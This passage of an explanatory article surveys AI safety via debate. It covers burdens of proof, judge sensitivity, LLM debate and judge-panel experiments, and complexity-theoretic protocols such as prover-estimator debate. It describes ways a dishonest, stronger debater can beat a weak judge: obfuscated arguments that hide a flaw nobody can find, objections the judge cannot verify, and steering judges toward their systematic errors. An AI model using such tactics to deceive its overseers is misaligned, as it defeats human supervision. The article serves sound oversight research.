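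The earlier debate with persistences of 0.8 and 0.2 meets this condition. The weaker advocate's costs there were 6.6 times its opponent's, and raising the stronger advocate's cost has these effects:

| Stronger advocate's cost | Judge accuracy | Weaker advocate wins when right | Stronger advocate wins when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.0% | 36% | 96% |
| 3.9 times as high | 67.7% | 54% | 81% |
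| 6.6 times as high, equal to the weaker one's | 66.8% | 67% | 67% |

Average accuracy hardly changes, because the gains when the weaker advocate is right nearly cancel the losses when the stronger advocate is right. Accuracy peaks before the two advocates' costs are equal.

If the stronger advocate's persistence is 0.8, raising its cost slightly improves accuracy only when the weaker advocate's persistence is below about 0.41. Even if the stronger advocate never gives up, the threshold is only about 0.48. With persistences of 0.8 and 0.5, raising the stronger advocate's cost until the two costs are equal lowers accuracy from 81% to 78%, but the weaker advocate wins 78% of the debates in which it is right, up from 69%. A designer who wants the most correct verdicts would leave the costs alone in this case, but one who mainly fears a strong liar might accept the lower accuracy.

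Gul and Pesendorfer also consider raising both advocates' costs by the same amount, which a designer could do without knowing who is stronger. The increase is proportionally larger for the advocate with lower costs, so it can improve accuracy if the gap in costs is large enough. With a 6.6-fold gap, where the stronger advocate's cost is 0.205, adding 0.1 to both costs lowers accuracy from 66.0% to 65.8%. With a 28-fold gap, the same addition raises accuracy from 54.7% to 54.9%. A uniform charge on evidence therefore does little to improve accuracy in this model.

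### When equal limits work against the truth

An equal cap on words can hurt the honest side if the truth takes longer to explain. In the Pashkov debate, a three-round limit would have ended the exchange before the honest debater quoted the passage about the stolen car.

A word limit can cancel the advantage of being right even when the debaters are equally capable. Suppose a complete honest case takes 600 words and a complete false case takes 200. Suppose also that a case cut to half its length has half its strength, and that being right doubles a debater's odds of winning. With at least 600 words each, the honest side wins 67% of the time. A limit of 300 words reduces this to 50%, and a limit of 200 or less reduces it to 40%.

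Giving both sides equal computation can cause the same problem. The dishonest side may only need to make a plausible claim, while the honest side has to find the error in it. If finding the error takes ten times as much computation as making the claim, a limit between those two amounts lets the dishonest side make its claim but prevents the honest side from finding the error.

A longer limit doesn't help if every false claim takes longer to refute than to make. If a claim takes 20 words and its refutation 100, a limit of 500 words per side allows 25 claims but only 5 refutations. Doubling the limit doubles both numbers. The designer could instead limit the number of claims, or give more words to whichever side is replying, which doesn't require knowing who is honest. But if the honest side is making the claims, the extra words would go to a dishonest critic, like the long-winded one in the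 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

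## How the judge's rules and abilities change the result

Besides applying handicaps and caps to the debaters, a designer can change how sure the judge must be before ruling for a side, how strongly it reacts to better arguments, whether it checks claims, and whether it decides alone.

### The burden of proof

A burden of proof is how strongly the judge must believe a side for that side to win. So far it has been 50% for both sides. In a 2006 draft of *The War of Information*, Gul and Pesendorfer work out which burden makes verdicts most accurate when evidence costs one advocate more than the other. They find that the advocate with the lower cost should face a burden above 50%. The best burden more than offsets the difference in cost, so the advocate with the higher cost wins more often.

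A higher burden of proof makes the stronger advocate produce more of the evidence, which it can do more easily than its opponent. Only the advocate who is behind produces more evidence. If the judge starts out 50% sure of the stronger advocate's side and that advocate must reach 70%, it has to produce evidence from the start, and it continues until the judge passes 70% or it gives up. The weaker advocate produces evidence only above 70%, and gives up when the judge reaches 75%. The judge is therefore 75% sure whenever the stronger advocate wins. With a burden of 50%, the judge was only 60% sure, because the weaker advocate gave up at that point.

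The next table shows the model's solution for the earlier debate, in which the weaker advocate's costs were 6.6 times its opponent's and both advocates were equally likely to be right.

| Belief the stronger advocate must reach | Judge accuracy | Weaker advocate wins when right | Stronger advocate wins when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 36% | 96% |
| 60% | 74% | 56% | 92% |
| 70% | 79% | 71% | 88% |
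| 86% | 83% | 89% | 77% |
| 95% | 79% | 97% | 61% |

Accuracy peaks at a burden of about 86%, equivalent to a handicap of 315 Elo points. At that burden, accuracy is only two percentage points below the 85% that the judge would reach if both advocates had the stronger one's low costs. Raising the stronger advocate's costs lifted accuracy to 67.7% at best.

The gain comes from the extra evidence, so the debaters must believe the judge will stick to the burden of proof. In equilibrium the judge never has to rule against its belief, because a burden of 86% ends the debate with the judge's belief at either 21% or 87%. A debate with a fixed number of rounds could stop with that belief at 70%, short of the burden, and the judge would then have to pick the answer it considers less likely. If the burden doesn't change how the debaters argue, a burden of 50% gives the most accurate verdicts.

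Another reason to place the burden of proof on one side is that it can give the judge more information. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties gives better verdicts, even if the lone arbitrator is as well informed as the parties are on average. The advantage comes from assigning the burden of proof well, which lets the arbitrator learn something even when neither party proves its case.

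An example shows why the better-informed debater should bear the burden of proof. Suppose a strong debater finds decisive proof 80% of the time when its answer is true, and a weak one finds it 40% of the time. Neither can forge proof, and each hides anything that helps its opponent. If both answers are equally likely at the start and neither debater shows proof, the strong debater's answer has only a 25% chance of being true, because the strong debater would probably have found proof of a true answer. The judge should therefore pick the weak debater's answer. Even if the strong debater is right on 70% of questions, its answer has only a 44% chance of being true when neither shows proof.

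If each debater is right half the time, a judge who puts the burden of proof on the strong debater is right 90% of the time, because the weak debater always wins when it is right and the strong one wins 80% of the time when it is right. If the burden is on the weak debater instead, the judge is right 70% of the time. An arbitrator who investigates alone, finds proof 60% of the time and otherwise guesses is right 80% of the time. Shin (1997) attributes the difference to increasing returns in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures*, meaning that each further improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last.

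The burden of proof has a second effect in the model in *Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021). The side that bears it searches harder for evidence and is more likely to end up better informed. Both effects depend on evidence that nobody can fake. A language model can always produce some response, so the judge would have to check whether a particular kind of evidence, such as a verified quotation, is missing. That check can mislead a judge who ends the debate before the honest side has quoted its best passage.

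Hay and Spier, in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, explain the burden of proof as a way to save money. A court needs less information if it chooses well which side must produce evidence. Assigning a burden of proof in a debate could also save computation and the judge's time, even when both debaters know the same things.

### When a more sensitive judge helps

A judge's sensitivity is how much it reacts to a difference in argument quality. Call it λ, as in the model by Froeb and colleagues. If the honest side's truth advantage is T and the capability gap against it is G, both in Elo points measured when λ is 1, then:

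honest side's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(λ(G − T)/400))

A more sensitive judge makes the favourite win more often but can't change which side is the favourite, because sensitivity multiplies the effects of truth and skill equally. In this table, the truth advantage is 100 points, and the averages are calculated with each debater arguing for the true answer half the time.

| Sensitivity (λ) | 50-point gap: weaker side wins when honest | 50-point gap: average | 200-point gap: weaker side wins when honest | 200-point gap: average |
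|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 54% | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| 1 | 57% | 64% | 36% | 60% |
| 2 | 64% | 74% | 24% | 60% |
| 4 | 76% | 86% | 9% | 55% |

When the skill gap between the debaters is 50 points, the advantage of arguing for the truth is larger than the advantage of skill, so a more sensitive judge improves every result. When the gap is 200 points, more sensitivity always hurts a weaker honest side, and beyond some level it also lowers the honest side's average win rate. More sensitivity can help if a handicap first removes the 200-point gap. With the judge's sensitivity (λ) set to 4, either debater would then win 91% of the time when honest.

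Misleading questions cause the same problem even when the debaters are equally strong. In the earlier example, the truth advantage is 300 points on half the questions and −100 on the rest. Raising λ from 1 to 4 lowers accuracy from 60% to 55%, because the judge becomes almost always right on the easy half and almost always wrong on the other.

More precise evidence helps whichever side is right, while a more sensitive judge also rewards skill. Gul and Pesendorfer show that as evidence becomes more precise, accuracy approaches 100% however unequal the advocates' costs are. Replacing a judge with a more capable one may have some of both effects. To check whether the new judge is any safer against strong debaters, a designer could measure how often those debaters win with false answers before and after the change.

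### Checking a critique or taking it on trust

A judge can also test an argument instead of just reacting to its quality. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using tasks the judge could see in full. A model called the proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and then defended it. A copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. After two rounds, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

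Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems from a set called CodeContests+ and all 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Each F1 score is high only if the judge finds most of the solutions of that kind without mislabelling many others, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

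| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater and judge | Debate's gain in macro-F1, in points | Judge verifies in consultancy | Judge verifies in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
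| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, and the changes in the other two were not statistically significant. The result for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, consultancy did better and debate's gain shrank to 7.3 points, which was still significant.

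In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who saw only the solution, and the judge checked the critique by tracing the code or testing the rule instead of just summarising it. Neither was true of the two pairings that failed.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at checking solutions. Models are usually better at checking solutions than at writing them, and these debaters solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but classified 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. They had this advantage in all five pairings, including the two in which debate didn't help, so it wasn't enough to make a critic useful.

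*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a success and a failure. In the success, the problem asked for a tree (a branching network) whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program set the minimum total at n, the number of nodes, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out that with three nodes the minimum is five, so a total of three is impossible. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

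In the failed case, a program gave the wrong result when its input was zero, and the critic said so. The judge drew up a table of checks but included a special rule for zero that the code did not contain. The judge then dismissed the critic's simple, correct objection with high confidence, without working through the code to test it.

In the successful pairings, debate cut the rate at which judges approved incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges wrongly rejected correct ones about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening. Judges who saw no rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a single independent critique may be enough for labeling answers, though they did not test whether rebuttals matter in training.

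It is hard to know which condition matters more, because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed together. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so some other ability might explain the difference. The verification rates for code come from only about 20 transcripts for each type of correct or incorrect verdict. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring both conditions on questions with known answers before using debate.

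The experiment also didn't test a strong dishonest side. The proposer and critic were copies of one model, and the critic was free to say what it thought. In the successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so its performance came largely from the critic's ability. A judge that verifies objections should resist false ones better than a judge that summarises, but a strong dishonest critic might choose objections that the judge can't verify.

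### When neither debater is right

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported much worse results, partly because some of their debates had two proposers. Each proposer wrote a solution, and the judge could approve both, one or neither. GPT-5-mini debated and the smaller GPT-5-nano judged. On programming problems where both solutions were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections seems to have convinced the judge that one of them must be right.

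Debate changed 21% of the judge's verdicts compared with seeing the solutions alone, and about three quarters of those changes were for the worse. Across 16 comparisons, which also included a pair of small Qwen models and debates with a single proposer, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, tied in 4 and did better in 1. Showing the judge only the solutions usually worked at least as well as debate or consultancy.

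Elasky and Nakasako found that debate can improve when the debater writes four versions of each speech and keeps the one with the highest score. On puzzles with a single GPT-5-mini proposer, this raised the judge's accuracy in debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On programming problems with one proposer, this selection slightly favoured consultancy. The later study's better results with stronger models suggest that the early failures came partly from weak judges. But it did not repeat the two-proposer design, so the problem of two wrong answers remains. A designer can reduce this problem by having the critic attack one solution without offering another.

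### Partial checks and cross-examination

A judge that checks only a few claims can do worse than one that checks none. In one small experiment, two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries, using descriptions that the judge could not see. The judge could ask another copy of the model yes-or-no questions about whether the description supported a claim. When the judge was also Llama 3.3 70B, the dishonest side won 1.9% of debates if the judge asked no questions, 8.8% with one question, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. A smaller Llama judge picked the false answer 18.6% of the time with no questions and 26.1% with two.

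The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from bad answers by the checker. In one case, the description said a country had paid a fine but did not mention a dispute, and the checker rejected the claim that the country had paid without dispute. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side, then trusted the rest of that side's argument.

A more careful checker might prevent the first kind of mistake, but a dishonest debater can always include some true statements. With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes, but there were only 39 debates. Each of the other results comes from 318 debates, but these used each of 106 questions three times and involved only one family of models.

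Cross-examination lets a debater do some of the checking by questioning its opponent. Many lawyers consider it an excellent way to find the truth, but critics say it can make an honest witness look like a liar. Fluet and Lanzi find that it can also lead both sides to gather less evidence.

In their example, a patient sues a doctor after a treatment causes harm. The patient wins if poor care is the more likely cause. An existing medical condition could also explain the harm, and half of patients have a record showing whether they had it. Patients hide records that hurt their case, but the doctor can search for them and, when a record exists, finds it 70% of the time. Under these rules the patient wins 88% of cases, and the court makes a mistake in 20.9%.

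Now the doctor's lawyer may cross-examine the patient. Every patient hiding a record looks evasive under questioning, but so do 26% of those without one. At first this replaces some wrongful wins for patients with wrongful wins for doctors, and the error rate stays at 20.9%. But the doctor no longer has a reason to search for records. The court realises this and becomes more suspicious of patients who show no record. The lawyer can then win with harsher questions that make 92% of patients without a record look evasive too. Patients now win only 37% of cases, and the error rate rises to 33.4%.

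Fluet and Lanzi also consider re-examination, in which the patient's own lawyer asks follow-up questions. This limits the number of honest people who look evasive, but both sides may still gather too little evidence. In a separate set of numerical examples, the judge is right 74% of the time with no questioning, 70% to 72% with cross-examination alone, and 73% to 74% with cross-examination and re-examination.

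These results assume that the two questioners are equally skilled. Fluet and Lanzi expect a less skilled re-examiner to repair only part of the damage. An honest debater facing a much more capable opponent might therefore do better if neither debater could question the other, or if a neutral examiner asked the questions.

### People, models and panels

The same debate can help one kind of judge but not another. Carro and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from language models. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

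Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The rise is statistically significant, but judging by the percentages, the group had only about 92 people, and they were still wrong about 42% of the time. In consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests they had learned something about the wider topic, but the group was too small for Carro and colleagues to rule out guessing.

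Human judges were more accurate when they were more confident. Accuracy was 61% across the single-judge and group-discussion experiments, and 75% among judgements made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence. Only 28% of judgements met that threshold. A designer could accept those judgements and send the rest for further review.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no particular beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but none of the other four commercial models improved significantly. Three small open models became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. The commercial models were right at least 84% of the time before the debate, so the debaters had less to teach them than to teach people. This fits the condition Elasky and colleagues found, that the critic must know better than the judge.

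Carro and colleagues told models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. When judges were given a false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. A model may treat an assigned belief as an instruction to obey, so its refusal to change its mind is weak evidence of how it would handle its own mistakes.

Several judges can vote instead of one deciding. Carro and colleagues grouped the human judgements and found that the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. That was the highest accuracy in the human experiments, but it comes from only about 72 group verdicts. Individual judges in much the same data were right 61% of the time after a debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the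 voting.

Voting has much the same effect as making a single judge more sensitive. If independent judges each pick the true answer 64% of the time, a majority of three picks it 70% of the time and a majority of seven 78%. If a strong dishonest side has reduced each judge to 36%, a majority of three is right only 30% of the time and a majority of seven 22%. Real judges share some mistakes, which makes extra votes less useful. In the experiments with models, voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and panels of seven were not significantly better than panels of three.

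Discussion among the judges helped only some panels. Human judges' accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after discussion. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%.

The difference came partly from how judges responded to being outnumbered. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the results from identical judges could challenge the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. But the judges were also under pressure to agree with the majority, so the results don't isolate the strength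 of the arguments. The mixed panels had different personas as well as different models, and either could have made the judges more independent.

Even a diverse panel can share a mistake, and a strong debater may learn to look for it. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a debate that tolerates some errors. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, and Bob may replace the human judge's answers on a small fraction ε of questions. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only when her argument would survive any set of errors that small. An honest Alice can still lose if her case depends on a single question.

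The value of ε also depends on which questions count towards it. People may get very few of the questions they normally meet wrong, but debaters could steer them towards unusual ones that they often get wrong. Irving suggests measuring errors on the questions that trained debaters raise, or limiting how often Bob can intervene on a known set of ordinary questions.

In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers, which would give a rough estimate of the error rate. Otherwise, designers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the system can guard against while still making progress, but people's real error rate could be higher.

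## Protocols that let a weaker honest side win

In the contests described so far, the judge weighs two arguments, so a debater with enough skill or effort can win despite being wrong. Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems take to solve, offers protocols that avoid this by making the debaters narrow their dispute to one small question, which is all the judge has to answer. If the judge answers correctly, eloquence doesn't help the dishonest side. But the dishonest side can still win if the honest side can't steer the dispute to the step where the false argument fails. The protocols differ mainly in how much ability the honest side needs to do this.

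### Narrowing the dispute to one step

Suppose Alice and Bob use recursive debate to settle whether a program prints "yes" after about a million steps. Alice claims it does, and Bob disputes this. The judge can check one step but not a million. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, there is an error in the first half or the second, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. Alice then states what the memory contains at the middle of that half, and Bob picks again. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

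If Alice is right and describes the memory correctly, every step is valid and Bob loses whichever halves he picks. If she is wrong, at least one half always contains an error, so Bob wins if he can tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software could work. Alice writes a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the function line by line, and Bob disputes a single call to a library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that a different version is installed. The judge only has to look up the version number.

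Each extra round doubles the length of the computation that a debate can cover, so 100 rounds cover 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. Irving and colleagues used this in 2018 to show that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge's work grows slowly, but an honest Bob still has to find out which half is wrong, and if there is no shortcut, he has to run the program. At a billion billion steps a second, 2^100 steps would take about 40,000 years.

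### A flaw that nobody can find

An honest debater may be unable to find the error in its opponent's argument even when the two are equally strong. Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard ones, so that both debaters know the argument has a flaw somewhere but neither can find it.

A quick test disproves the claim that 91 is prime. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 64. This test does not reveal which numbers divide 91.

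Alice argues that 91 is prime because it has no divisor from 2 to 3, from 4 to 5, from 6 to 7 or from 8 to 9. These ranges are enough, because any composite number below 100 has a divisor from 2 to 9. Only her third claim is false, since 7 divides 91, and Bob soon finds it.

If 91 is replaced with a 600-digit product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each, a similar test still shows almost at once that the number isn't prime. But there is no known efficient way to find its factors, and RSA encryption depends on this. Alice splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob picks one range, she splits it into ten again, and after about 300 rounds a single candidate is left. Bob can only guess at each round, so his chance of ending at a factor is about 1 in 10^300.

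Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she doesn't need to be stronger than Bob. In this example the judge could run the quick test, but most questions don't have one. The judge also can't rule for Bob whenever he claims there is a hidden flaw, because a dishonest Bob could claim the same about a true argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that arguments with hidden flaws arose naturally in earlier experiments, so debaters may not need to plan them.

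### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, introduced in 2023, Alice has to write out every step of her argument at the start. In the simplest version, Bob then names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks it. An honest Bob can find a wrong step by redoing every step, which takes about as much work as writing them. Alice can no longer rely on claims about ranges of divisors, because she would have to write out her check of every candidate, and there are about 10^300 of them.

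This version assumes that each step has a definite right answer. Many steps in a real argument depend on human judgement, and people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed a second version, in which a step can be a yes-or-no question that people answer "yes" with some probability. Alice claims that a set of instructions leads to a final "yes" at least two thirds of the time. The guarantee covers cases where this is true and cases where the real figure is below one third. The debate runs as follows:

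1. At each step, Alice reports the probability that the answer is "yes", given the answers recorded so far.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, she records a "yes", and otherwise a "no".
3. Bob may stop the debate at any step and challenge Alice's probability.
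4. After a challenge, the judge collects many fresh human answers to that one question. Bob wins if the share of "yes" answers differs from Alice's probability by more than a small tolerance. Otherwise Alice wins.
5. If Bob never challenges, the last recorded answer decides the debate.

Separate copies of the debaters supply the random numbers, so neither side can adjust its number to suit the other's.

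In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and reports a 75% probability that people would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob challenges this estimate, and the judge asks human raters whether they see a clear flaw. If close to 75% of them do, Alice wins.

### Why unlimited computation does not help the liar

An honest Alice predicts the human answer to each question many times and reports the share of "yes" answers. An honest Bob makes the same predictions and challenges the first report that differs too much from his own estimate. The work for each of them grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, so it is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Exponential work can double with each small increase in size.

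A dishonest Alice may have unlimited computation, but Bob can redo each step of her argument. If she tries to turn a "no" into a "yes" by misreporting one probability by a lot, Bob will notice. If she instead misreports many by amounts too small to notice, the result can't change by much, because the protocol sets the tolerance low enough. She can't rig the random draws either, because adding Bob's random number to any number she picks and keeping only the fractional part gives a random result. A dishonest Bob with unlimited computation also fails, because if he challenges a correct report, the fresh answers will almost always confirm it.

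The tolerance depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final result is to small shifts in judgement. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most a small amount, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by less than K times that amount. In the most favourable case that Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss, K stays the same however long the argument is.

Suppose K is 1. The protocol sets a number d to 150K, which is 150, and the tolerance to 1/(4d), or about 0.17 percentage points. To measure a share that precisely, it has the judge collect:

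192 × d² × ln 100 = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million answers

All of these answers are to the same question. The number needed doesn't depend on the argument's length, but it grows with the square of K, so a K of 2 would require about 80 million answers. The proof uses a loose statistical bound. A standard large-sample approximation gives about 1.9 million answers for the same reliability, which is still far too many to collect from people for one verdict.

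With these constants, having people answer every question in the argument once takes fewer human answers than a challenge, unless the argument has more than about 20 million questions. The honest side needs even more answers, but it can simulate them. For an argument of 1,000 questions, it makes about 50 million predictions per question, or 50 billion in all.

The honest side is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning each debate. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict raises this to 99%. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* gives a computer-checked proof that the protocol works, using somewhat different definitions and constants.

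### Estimating where the flaw might be

Full arguments are often too long to write out, so prover-estimator debate returns to splitting claims into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the false part. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true, including how it depends on whether the others are true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

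Alice says whether Bob's probability for a claim is too high or too low. She scores points in proportion to his error if she is right, and loses points if she is wrong. Until the last round, the error is the difference between that probability and the one implied by his estimates for the claim's parts. In the last round, human judgement replaces those estimates. Alice also earns a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

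In the 600-digit example, Bob knows that the number isn't prime. Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor and that neither debater knows which. Bob can then consistently put the probability that the number is prime at zero and say that each range is 90% likely to be empty.

Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If the judge could check the range immediately, she would gain 0.1 points the 90% of the time it was empty and lose 0.9 points the rest of the time. Her argument is still as hard to refute as before, but on average she would no longer gain anything by making it.

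### Why the argument must be stable

The same rules can leave an honest Alice with almost no reward. Suppose the number is prime, and a dishonest Bob claims that one of the ten ranges contains a factor. He gives each range a 90% chance of being empty, so he is wrong by only 10 percentage points on each. When Alice splits one of those ranges into ten, he spreads the remaining 10% over the parts and is wrong by one point on each. By the last round his error is too small to earn her a useful reward, although his first estimate was completely wrong.

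Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument has stability ρ if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ·ε, even if the errors tend to occur together. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. If the conclusion depends on ten subclaims all being true, ρ is 10.

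A claim that most studies support a drug can be much more stable. If 66 of 99 studies support it, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. To deny the majority, a dishonest Bob has to be wrong by about a quarter on at least one study, and Alice can pick that study. Here ρ is about 4, so his error shrinks by at most a factor of four each round. The available reward grows by the same factor, so an honest Alice can earn back whatever she lost earlier.

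Under these conditions, an honest prover's expected reward is positive against an estimator with any amount of computation. An honest estimator has no such guarantee against a much stronger prover, because the proof requires the estimator to use more computation than the prover. The estimator's extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the result is useful only when the prover splits a claim into a few parts at a time. Halving the advantage that a dishonest prover can keep also quadruples the estimator's work.

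This protection holds on average over many questions and doesn't depend on stability. It comes from a strategy that Bob fits to Alice's. The proof that such a strategy exists uses the right answers to construct it, so Bob can't follow the same steps in practice.

The drawback is that Alice can lose with a true argument if it is unstable. Long mathematical proofs are an example, because one wrong line can invalidate everything after it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check mathematical subclaims while debate handles uncertain evidence. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the earlier preprint's definition of stability.

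### Sampling instead of searching

Li, Xun and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026). Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true, and her answers must imply the claim. Bob then checks whether the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them. If it does, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with that one. After a fixed number of levels, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true.

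Suppose again that Alice says 66 of 99 studies support the drug, but most do not. Her claims about at least 17 of the 66 must be false, so checking one at random would reveal a false claim at least 26% of the time. If she had claimed only 50 supporting studies, a single false claim could change the majority, and a random check might reveal it only 2% of the time. Bob could reject that argument as too fragile without knowing whether it was false.

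This check is based on a measure called fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Some sets of subclaims would reverse the conclusion if all of Alice's answers in the set were wrong. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, tᵢ, so that the weights in every such set add up to at least 1 and the total of all the weights is as small as possible. That total is ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong and Bob picks each subclaim with probability tᵢ/ρ, his chance of picking one she answered wrongly is at least 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 studies gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

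The chance of catching a lie in a single debate falls with each added level. If the limit on ρ is 4 and there are three levels, Bob reaches a false final subclaim in at least 1 debate out of 64. An honest Alice never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. Running the debate 293 times gives at least a 99% chance of catching a false claim. If each claim splits into 99 parts, checking everything would require judging about 970,000 final subclaims.

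Bob only has to work out how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, without solving any of them or knowing which is false. A weak but honest Bob can therefore beat a far stronger Alice, provided he can run enough debates. An honest Alice needs more ability, because she has to find a stable way to split the claim and know the right answer to every subclaim she lists.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the honest estimator's guarantee holds only on average.

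The argument about ranges of divisors still fails here, even when the number is prime, because its sensitivity is 10 at every level. But an honest Alice can make a better argument using the Miller–Rabin test, which checks a number using a second number, called a base. A prime passes with every base, while an odd number that isn't prime fails with at least three quarters of them. Alice can argue that her number is prime because it passes with every base, although passing with most would be enough. The results for about half of the bases would have to be wrong to reverse this conclusion, so ρ is about 2, and Bob can pick a base at random for the judge to check.

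A protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking questions cannot do much better on arguments of this kind. Li and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to ρ^d, where d is the number of levels, even if the judge sees the whole argument and has an honest Bob's help. Doing much better would require using some known structure in how people judge.

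### How little the judge has to read

The judge's reading also takes time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or single yes-or-no entries, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict.

One protocol starts with a calculation made of simple logic operations, each of which combines two bits. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every operation, and the other, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong. With a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the operation Bob chose, one for Alice's result, and two for its inputs. Doubling the number of operations adds only one bit.

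The same method can check a judge's reasoning about an earlier debate. Alice writes out how the judge would reach a verdict from the transcript, and Bob points to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the amount the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The judge can't read much less than that. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read at least 20 bits, and random sampling reduces this by at most about three bits.

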